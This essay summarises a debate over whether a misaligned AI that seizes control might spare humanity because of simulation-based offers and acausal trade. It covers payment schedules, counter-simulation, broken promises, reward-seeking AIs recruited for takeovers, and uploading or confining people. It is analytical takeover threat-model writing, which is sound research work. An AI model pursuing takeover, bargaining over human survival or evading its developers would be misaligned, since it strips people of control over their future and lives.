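An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) responds to simulators but not to payment in another branch. If it has linear returns and calculates carefully, it too should care only about the total payment. Matolcsi wants to run many simulations partly because the first AI to take over might be less careful and, for example, ignore any possibility it considers less than 5% likely. Suppose p is 1/100 and humans are willing to pay 120 planets in each world they win. If they run one simulation and pay that AI all 120, the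 AI sees only a 1% chance that it is in the simulation and ignores the offer. If they run six simulations and pay 20 planets in each, the chance rises to 5.7% and the AI takes the offer seriously.

An AI that ignored small chances in this way could also undermine the humans' offer through counter-simulation. By running just one simulation in each universe it won, it could bring the 5.7% down to about 3%, and its younger self would ignore the offer again. But an AI that strictly followed CDT would have no reason to do this, because by the time it had the resources to run the simulation, it could no longer change its younger self's decision. Counter-simulation is therefore mainly a problem with an AI that counts copies of itself and also treats its own future plans as evidence about where it is.

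### AIs that ignore the argument

Some AIs might not respond to such an offer. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up "a nice, tangible planet that is right here" for simulators it has never seen. He guesses that an AI with this attitude wouldn't manage the complicated plot needed to escape from its owners and take over the world. But he admits that some people who are very shrewd about politics and deception would never take a simulation argument seriously.

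A commenter compares the proposal to someone running after the AI and stammering about the simulation argument while it turns everyone into paperclips. Matolcsi is sympathetic to this objection. He notes that nearly everyone else in the discussion assumes the AI will behave optimally, but he thinks it might not be very thoughtful about such questions.

Others doubt that a thoughtful AI would reach the same conclusion. One commenter says that people are confused about how to reason from the possibility that they are in a simulation, and assume that an AI will be confused in the same way. Another compares the literature on acausal trade to particle physics before 2012. Physicists correctly expected to find the Higgs boson, but many also expected to find other new particles with it. They wrote thousands of papers about those particles, but only the Higgs was found. Similarly, a superintelligence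 might have strange reasons for acting that nobody has thought of yet.

It is also unclear how the AI would come to believe in the offer. One commenter expects an AI to ignore an offer it reads about in its training data, because the internet contains a lot of nonsense. A more impressive message from a powerful being might persuade the AI, but it would also show that such a being exists in the AI's own universe. Matolcsi doesn't rely on a special message, because he expects the AI to think of successful humans as likely simulators anyway.

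### Whether accepting would leave the AI open to exploitation

Several commenters think that an AI willing to accept such an offer could be tricked into anything. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward in return. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can promise so much that handing over the wallet seems worthwhile on average. One commenter argues that an AI vulnerable to this could never take over the world, because others would learn to exploit it.

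The reply to the comparison with Pascal's mugging is that Matolcsi's offer leaves the AI with more of what it wants and, at least in its basic form, doesn't rely on tiny probabilities and unlimited promises. If humans offer ten planets in exchange for one, the AI should accept only if it thinks it has at least a one in eleven chance of receiving them. But if humans almost never win and have to promise each AI a huge reward to make up for this, the offer starts to look more like Pascal's mugging.

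Another commenter objects that the bet is unfair because one side knows much more than the other. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, looks at it, and offers you 99 to 1 odds that it landed heads. You should suspect that they offer this bet only when they have seen tails. The simulators likewise know whether the AI is in a simulation, and the AI doesn't.

The person with the coin makes money by choosing when to offer the bet. The simulators don't have that choice if they do create the simulated AIs and reward the ones that spare people. Each AI in base reality loses a planet and each one in a simulation gains ten, so AIs gain overall if there are enough simulations. The coin is a better comparison if humans break their promise, as Wei Dai thinks they might. People who expect an AI takeover have an incentive to promise a reward, because they will never have to provide it if they lose.

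One commenter expects grown superintelligences to retaliate against anyone who fools young ones. Matolcsi repeats that his offers are good deals, not tricks. A simulated AI is wrong if it concludes that its world is real, but this matters little if it gets the ten planets.

### Other offers the AI might prefer

Soares thinks the strongest competition may come from AIs that have won in other branches, and that most of them wouldn't use simulations. For example, a staple maximiser might turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turned its last planet into staples. If the staple maximiser's branch had more weight than the branches where humans survive, its offer could be more attractive than the humans' offer.

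But if both AIs have linear returns, they can't both gain from this exchange. Let w be the weight of the staple maximiser's branch and v the weight of the paperclip maximiser's. The paperclip maximiser gains if 2w is greater than v, and the staple maximiser gains if 2w is less than v. They would need some other reason to trade, such as one of them having diminishing returns and caring little about its last few planets, or each being better placed to make what the other wants. Matolcsi also mentions objects that serve as both paperclips and corkscrews, if making one takes fewer resources than making a separate paperclip and corkscrew.

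Even when such a trade works, the AI may still be able to accept the humans' offer. It can take every offer that is worth more to it than what it gives up, as long as it can carry them all out. For example, it could make staples on another planet and still leave the Earth alone. The offers conflict only if someone else wants the Earth itself, or wants the AI to expand during the months when it would otherwise be protecting people. Matolcsi expects such bidders to be rare because, unlike humans, they have nothing on Earth that they already want to protect.

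Another commenter asks why a misaligned AI wouldn't copy the proposal and reward simulated AIs for adopting its goals. A young AI facing many such simulators might look for a goal that would satisfy as many of them as possible, then change itself to pursue it. Greenblatt doesn't think having many simulators is a serious problem if the AI has roughly linear returns and a sound decision theory. Such an AI would spare people if the combined offers from everyone who wanted to save civilisations like ours were worth more than it would lose by sparing them. It wouldn't need to decide which simulator was the most likely.

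### Appeasing a god of the crows

If an AI should spare humans because humans might be simulating it, then perhaps humans should be kind to crows in case crows are simulating us. In some other history, the descendants of crows might have become intelligent, built an AI that served them, and begun simulating worlds where primates won. A commenter warns people not to badly offend the "Corvid-god", and extends the argument to whales, elephants and Neanderthals.

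One reply is that people can wait until they are about to build their own simulations to consider what the god of the crows wants. The objector answers that this would be too late, because Matolcsi wants the AI to spare people before it can build powerful simulations. By the same logic, humans should stop mistreating crows now.

Matolcsi agrees that people should treat animals well and that the argument gives them a little extra reason to. But he doesn't think the two cases are equally strong. He doubts that many future humans would simulate worlds where crows build an industrial civilisation while primates remain at the level of baboons, then reward the crows for treating the baboons kindly. People today don't care much more about baboons than about hippos, even though baboons are closer relatives. He expects intelligent descendants of crows to care just as little about ordinary crows.

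Humans who survive the arrival of AI will have a different relationship with the people it might have killed. Some survivors will have been alive in 2024 and will remember being afraid for their families. By contrast, Matolcsi points out, no crow 50 million years ago worried about losing a war with the primates or wished someone would give the primates a reason to be kind.

Matolcsi's point about family feeling answers the objection about crows better than it answers a related worry about older coalitions. One commenter supposes, as rough figures, that relatives of crocodiles living in the Triassic had a 20% chance of eventually producing an aligned AI, and that humans do so in only 0.01% of histories. The crocodile relatives' descendants would then own 2,000 times as much as humanity's, and the commenter suggests that an AI would try to find out what the dominant coalition wanted and trade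 with it. Matolcsi's point doesn't show that this coalition would leave humans anything.

But the older coalition might not want the Earth, and it could have everything else. Even with only 0.01% of the weight, humans could compensate an AI for losing a billionth of its universe by giving up about a hundred-thousandth of their own. An AI that left the Earth alone would also spare the crows, though it would not stop people from mistreating them.

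Matolcsi accepts that an AI's reasons to suspect it is in a simulation are also reasons for people to suspect that they are in one. He tentatively concludes that this shouldn't affect what people do, because, unlike the AI, they can't make a good guess at what their simulators want beyond ordinary morality.

### Choosing before the AI knows enough

Greenblatt points out that sparing people demands the most of the AI during and just after the takeover, when it may still be bad at predicting whether a distant civilisation will compensate it.

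A commenter suggests that the AI could keep humans alive until it can run simulations powerful enough to work out whether anyone will reward it for doing so. If nobody will, it could kill everyone then. By waiting, it would avoid giving up the Earth's sunlight for nothing, but it would still have to accept the early delay.

The early delay would lose the AI far more than leaving the solar system to humans later. If the delay loses it a billionth of its universe, and the solar system is one part in 4 × 10²², the loss from the delay is about 40 trillion times larger. An AI that has kept people alive through the early stage has therefore already made nearly all of the sacrifice. Very slight kindness, or a small chance of selling humans to friendly aliens, might be enough to stop it from killing them later. A pure paperclip maximiser with no prospect of any reward would still kill them, because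 it could make paperclips from the solar system's metal.

Whether waiting helps humans depends on the AI's decision theory. If an AI that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) investigates and finds that humans in other worlds will reward it, it has reason to keep sparing people even after it becomes certain that its own world is real, because the reward was always going to arrive in other worlds. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) loses its reason to spare anyone when it learns the same thing, because it now knows that no simulators are running its world and could reward it. Matolcsi therefore forbids the simulated AIs to investigate before they have bound themselves. While a CDT AI is still unsure whether it is in a simulation, it can see that binding itself would cause any simulators to reward it.

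Simulations also make the early choice easier to influence. If a young AI only has to guess what anyone watching would want it to do, it doesn't have to predict a distant civilisation in detail. If it is in a simulation, its early behaviour determines whether it gets the ten planets.

### Whether an AI could keep a promise

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence wouldn't honour a deal it made with humans before it became superintelligent. In its main example, a company under pressure from a reckless rival lets its AI grow into a superintelligence in return for the AI's promise of a significant share of the universe.

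First, the AI is unlikely to have anything like human honour. People who deal with each other repeatedly benefit from a reputation for keeping their word. Genes for keeping promises only when reputation was at stake couldn't easily evolve, so our ancestors evolved a general dislike of cheating instead. Training an AI probably won't produce the same shortcut. Even among humans, honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger, as when European settlers in America broke treaties with tribes that could no longer resist them. And if developers trained an AI to value keeping deals, it might end up satisfying that value in some strange way that did nothing for the people it had made deals with.

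The AI also would have no practical reason to keep its word, because people can't tell which AIs will keep theirs. If Anyone Builds It compares them to someone paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. If nine cars in ten worked, the buyer would gain $1,000 on average. But salesmen who can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out the broken ones. An AI might likewise cheat anyone who can't read its mind, as in Soares's example of the boxed AI.

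Parties who can read each other's minds have a way to cooperate. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a program called FairBot for a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each program can read the other's code. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences might do something similar, but humans can't read an AI's mind well enough to cooperate with it this way.

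This is a strong argument against letting an AI out in return for a promise, but a much weaker one against Matolcsi's proposal, which doesn't ask anyone to trust the AI's word. The simulators give the AI ten planets only after their own superintelligence has checked the AI's commitment. The AI still has to trust them to do this, but it can want the planets without valuing honour.

If Anyone Builds It raises another problem that does apply here. A young AI might sincerely intend to keep a promise but be wrong about what it will want when it is smarter. Few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. Simulators could notice that a simulated AI had failed to bind its later self, but in base reality nobody would be checking, and people would find out only when the smarter AI came to take the Earth.

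Matolcsi expects the AI to learn how to control its successors for its own purposes, but a rule about leaving the Earth alone may be harder to preserve than a goal. A successor that wants paperclips has a reason to keep wanting them, since it would otherwise make fewer, but it also has a reason to look for a way around a rule that stops it from using a planet full of metal. The AI could try to solve this by making human freedom part of what its successor wants. For example, it could build a successor that values a free Earth as much as ten planets of paperclips. That successor would lose by its own standards if it used the Earth for paperclips, so it would have a reason to preserve this goal too.

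Nobody knows whether an AI that had only just become able to take over the world could do this reliably. An AI with rivals close behind might also lack the time to try.

### AIs that want to be rewarded

An AI might respond to distant rewards without thinking much about decision theory if training had made it want reward itself. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AIs that seek things such as reward or being chosen for deployment. Many would take little to satisfy, which makes them easy to manipulate. Other misaligned AIs, or people trying to seize power, might persuade them to help disempower their developers. Redwood Research warns that such AIs might also respond to incentives from people with no access to the AI project.

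An AI that acts on promises of reward could be much easier to influence than a paperclip maximiser. It might spare people because someone in the far future had promised to reward copies of it for doing so. But it would respond just as readily to anyone else's promise, including one from someone who wanted its help with a takeover in the first place. Although people could easily offer such an AI a reward for leaving them alive, they would be safer if it had never learned to act on offers from strangers.

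## What spared humans would have without control

An AI that accepts the offer to spare humans could leave eight billion people living much as they do now, keep a few thousand in a reserve, or store everyone's brain scans, and count any of these as human survival. Nobody in its own world could make it choose the first. Its choice would depend on what it thinks its distant benefactors want and how much more they would give for one outcome than another.

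### Asking for something the AI can understand

Soares thinks people couldn't ask for what they want even if the AI were willing to provide it. In his example, humans want only diamonds and ask the AI to fill half the universe with them. When it asks what a diamond is, they answer that it is four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern. A mind that doesn't think in English could satisfy this description in many ways that people would find worthless. They could instead ask the AI to make them smarter and consult them later, but they would have to explain which changes to a mind make it smarter and which ones replace its values.

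Goodness is harder to define than diamonds, and Soares argues that examples don't solve the problem. Suppose people train the AI on a long list of outcomes they have labelled good or bad. They will have labelled some bad outcomes good because those outcomes look good. A clever AI can find these cases and conclude that the labels show what people approve of, which isn't quite the same as what is good. If it then aims for approval, it may build things that only look good. Asking for what people would endorse on reflection gets closer, but the AI's mind will contain many similar concepts, most of them wrong.

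In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi replies that the AI only needs to predict what its simulators would approve of, as it did with people in training. Soares's point about labels still applies, since an AI that predicts approval will aim for whatever looks good to the simulators. But in Matolcsi's scheme the simulators have a superintelligence to inspect the AI's work, so an Earth that only looked free probably wouldn't fool them. An AI in base reality has no simulators judging it, but it has to act as if it did until it has bound itself.

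Matolcsi also asks for something simpler than an ideal future. He wants people left alone so that the next generation can grow up, have children and keep improving the planet in its own way. He pictures his moral views as a parliament whose utilitarian members don't want the trade at all. The trade therefore only has to satisfy the members who don't want his friends and their children to be killed, and those members don't need a perfect world.

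Even "leave people alone" is vague in places. The AI has to stop people from building a rival, which could mean anything from inspecting large data centres to banning computers. It also has to stop them from wiping themselves out, but it might allow a war that killed only a tenth of humanity. Still, a mistake here does less damage than a mistake about what to do with half the universe. People would keep their families and most of their lives if the AI banned too many kinds of computer, whereas the result may be worth nothing to anyone if it misunderstood what to build across billions of galaxies.

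### Ten planets, two planets or twenty

The AI can infer from Matolcsi's graded payments which kinds of survival he values most. He doesn't expect to run the simulations himself, but he thinks whoever does will have similar principles.

| What the AI does | Payment in planets |
|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone | 10 |
| Leaves people alone after killing some during the takeover | 10, less an amount in proportion to the number killed |
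| Leaves some human population permanently free | 2 |
| Kills everyone physically but runs faithful uploads | 2 |
| Leaves everyone alone and makes improvements that people accept | 20 |

The improvements he suggests include ending animal suffering in a way that doesn't bother people much, and running a pleasant simulated afterlife for those who consent. The changes would require his approval in the future and no serious objection from the people then living on Earth. He promises to be conservative about this and to defer largely to what people in 2024 would have wanted.

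He doesn't say exactly how the deduction for killing fits with the two-planet minimum. If the AI lost one planet for every tenth of humanity it killed, it would reach the minimum after killing four fifths, and could then kill nearly everyone else without losing more, as long as some free population remained. Simulators could avoid this by spreading the eight-planet difference evenly over all eight billion people, so that the AI lost one planet for each billion it killed.

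The reward for uploads also raises the reward needed to have people left alone. Suppose the AI can scan everyone with almost no delay. If it earns a reward P for leaving people alone and a fifth of that for uploads, it gains only 0.8P more by leaving them alone than by uploading them. P therefore has to be a quarter larger than if uploads earned nothing. With the basic figures, an AI that cared about delay would scan everyone, kill them and settle for two planets. Matolcsi's promise to compensate the AI for delay would have to cover this difference too. But if simulators offered nothing for uploads, an AI that was going to kill everyone anyway would have less reason to keep the scans.

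### Scans, reserves and contented captives

Matolcsi would reward the AI for uploads only if his superintelligent advisers assured him that the uploads had experiences like the original people's. Even then, he would give at most two planets, because he wants people to stay physically alive. That limit is a compromise between seeing an upload as the same person, which might justify nearly the full ten planets, and seeing it as a copy of a murder victim, which might justify none.

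If a copy is enough, it isn't obvious why anyone should bargain for the Earth. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, TsviBT points out that people could just ask the AI to kill everyone instantly and painlessly, then simulate the same people in their own world. Avturchin imagines using quantum randomness to create a file that might describe a particular dead person. The file would almost certainly describe someone else, but if people in all the other quantum branches did the same, every possible person would come back in some branch.

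Soares doesn't think it would be honest to tell people they will survive this way. The person who wakes up may share their genes and childhood but have lived a different life for many years since. His objection is weaker for a scan made at the moment of death, since the copy would remember everything up to that point.

An AI might also scan people, kill them and give them new bodies a few years later, when its industry no longer needed the Earth. Habryka thinks it might do something like this, but he would be surprised if it left the people now alive unharmed. Matolcsi's list doesn't cover this case. The new people would be free and remember their old lives. They would also have bodies, so the lack of one would no longer be a reason to offer the AI less. But anyone who believes that destroying a brain kills the person would count this as eight billion deaths. Habryka doubts that "dying" means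 much once an AI can rebuild brains from scratch.

A small reserve serves Matolcsi's main motive less well, because if only ten thousand people survive, nearly everyone's friends and children are dead. But he also wants human society to continue in the normal way, and a free population could carry on at least some of it.

Matolcsi would reward the AI for a surviving population only if it is free, so an AI that kept people happy with drugs or constant persuasion would not earn the reward. The bonus for improvements could tempt the AI to do something similar. If the people on Earth must not object to a change, the AI could either make the change acceptable or alter the people. Matolcsi's promise to defer to the people of 2024 makes altering people less useful, because a later AI can't change what people wanted in 2024.

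Some kinds of survival could be worse than death. A commenter replying to Christiano asks why an AI with a trace of kindness shouldn't also have a trace of other human motives, such as enjoying enemies' suffering or arbitrary power over others. For selfish reasons, the commenter might prefer the AI to kill everyone, and would hope to continue as a copy elsewhere. Christiano agrees that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, but he sees little reason for training to produce spite, because spite wouldn't help the AI score well. The commenter suggests that spite could arise when developers train AIs against one another or try to teach an AI a sense of justice.

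Matolcsi's payments would give a cruel AI a reason to treat people decently only if it wanted the planets more than it wanted to hurt people.

### What people could no longer do

People who were alive and free on Earth would still have no way to enforce the agreement, because in base reality they could complain only to the AI. If a later version of the AI decided after a thousand years that people could be just as free with half the sunlight, they would have no court or rival power to turn to. They also couldn't build an aligned AI to protect them, because preventing other dangerous AIs is part of what Matolcsi would reward, and the AI in charge would decide which ones were dangerous.

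This restriction could also hold back progress in many other areas. If the best route to curing ageing required a very capable AI, people might have to do without the cure or ask the ruling AI for it. The ruling AI might provide it in the hope of earning the extra ten planets, but the basic agreement wouldn't require it to.

The agreement also has to last only about a billion years, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth too hot for people by then. They would then need to shade the planet or leave it, and everything beyond it would belong to the AI. They would have no influence over how the AI used the rest of the universe, even if it filled other galaxies with suffering.

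Control of the solar system would solve some of these problems. Ryan Greenblatt thinks a trade that eventually gives it to humans is "pretty doable", because the AI's main sacrifice comes earlier. People would have about two billion times as much sunlight as the Earth receives, and somewhere else to live when the Earth became uninhabitable. They would probably have to wait, because the AI would want nearby metal and energy most while it was building its first probes. They would still depend on the AI to respect the border.

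### Whether survival alone is worth much

Habryka's main concern is that humanity would lose nearly all of its future. He says the deaths of a few billion people would set the population back a few decades, which is "basically nothing in the big picture". He thinks most people would agree that losing that future is far worse, because they believe each generation should look after the world for the next.

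Greenblatt also cares mostly about the long-term future, but he doubts that most people's concern grows with the amount of space humans control. He suspects, though he isn't sure, that most people wouldn't think it extremely bad if an AI eventually left humans in charge of the solar system and took the rest of the universe.

People can care about future generations without caring how many galaxies those generations own, since a free Earth would still have grandchildren, music and scientific discoveries. Protecting those generations may require some control, however, because people who depend entirely on an AI can't promise their grandchildren that it will keep leaving them alone.

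Greenblatt, who mainly cares about the long run, thinks an AI takeover would be worse than human extinction from, say, a pandemic. After such a pandemic, other primates or their relatives would probably evolve into a new civilisation, and he would rather that civilisation controlled the universe than a misaligned AI did. Keeping a few billion humans alive on one planet wouldn't change this comparison much.

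The disagreement is easier to see with some invented values. Suppose a future that humans control is worth 1, the death of everyone under a misaligned AI is worth 0, and a spared Earth without human control is worth v. If people survive a takeover with probability s, the expected loss from a takeover is 1 − s·v.

| Value v of a spared Earth | Loss if the chance of death is 90% | Loss if the chance of death is 50% | Second loss as a share of the first |
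|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 79% |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 56% |

For someone like Habryka, v is close to zero, so even a large improvement in people's chances of survival barely changes how bad a takeover is. The same improvement could remove almost half of the loss for someone who mainly wants their family to live.

Christiano, who puts the chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone at about 50%, says that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death is about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. If alarm is proportional to the expected loss, he is valuing a spared Earth at about 70% as much as a future under human control. The commenter who worried about cruel AIs finds a 95% chance that an AI kills everyone almost twice as alarming as a 50% chance. That would follow only if survivors lost almost nothing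 by living under the AI, and the commenter doubts that survival would be anywhere near that good.

### Whether to tell people that everyone dies

Matolcsi thinks people can still truthfully warn that there is a fairly large chance AI will kill their children, because his proposal might fail and the takeover itself could be very violent. But he would put more emphasis on the warning that AIs would rule over humanity. He expects people to dislike that prospect anyway, and the warning is easier to justify than a prediction that everyone will die. He likes Christiano's statement that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions, and would probably be an irreversible mistake even if it didn't.

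When Greenblatt suggests similar wording in the comments, Habryka objects that it leaves out by far the largest loss. Greenblatt then adds that a takeover would end humanity's control over its future. He also suggests comparing the takeover to one by hostile aliens whose values people might not recognise.

This meets Habryka's complaint about the size of the loss, but they still disagree about whether everyone would die. Habryka stands by "literally everyone you know dies", while Greenblatt isn't sure the chance of that is above 50%. Habryka particularly dislikes telling people, before they understand how much they would have lost, that the AI will leave them alone, because he expects it to remake them and everything around them. Soares thinks it is fair to say that the AIs will kill us all. He is often happy to add the caveat that aliens might buy our brain scans, but doesn't accept that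 he always has to.

Part of the disagreement is about how readers understand these warnings. Matolcsi predicts a poll would show that most readers of Soares's essay concluded that decision theory couldn't save their families. Habryka reads the essay more narrowly, as saying that such arguments give no extra hope to anyone already pessimistic about alignment. Carl Shulman, another commenter, suggests asking language models to imitate a range of readers and say how they understood the essay. He also strongly agrees with Matolcsi's complaint about people who appeal to children's deaths but wouldn't pay to prevent them.

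Habryka also defends Soares's essay because it refutes weak arguments that were meant to change what people do now. He considers this more important than answering Matolcsi's argument, which he doesn't think should change anyone's actions. Greenblatt responds that anyone who refutes weak arguments should mention the stronger ones that sound similar. He thinks Soares and Yudkowsky have both failed to do this.

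Telling people they might survive a takeover could also make them less careful about preventing one. The commenter who debated this with Christiano fears that Christiano's remarks about kindness will lead readers to imagine that half of all takeovers would produce small utopias where everyone lives a long and happy life. Someone who expects to die of old age if AI development stops might think that gamble worth taking. The commenter therefore thought "everyone dies" might be a reasonable simplification, like the ones teachers use with children, but later regretted the comparison. Another writer worries that people who expect to survive a takeover will put less effort into preventing one and more into making sure China doesn't build powerful AI first.

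Christiano replies that the simplified message is wrong, and that people shouldn't defend it in an argument just because the truth is complicated. He also doubts that the number matters much, since people's reactions depend more on whether they believe a takeover could happen at all. Another commenter compares the risk to that of a house flooding this week, where the owner would take precautions whether the chance was 30% or 80%. Someone else thinks a 50% chance of death might motivate people more than a 90% chance, because they would feel more able to change the outcome.

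These guesses about how audiences react don't make it more accurate to say that everyone will die. A warning that describes the loss of control as certain and the deaths as likely would cover what Habryka and Greenblatt each care about, and would let listeners decide how much a spared Earth is worth.
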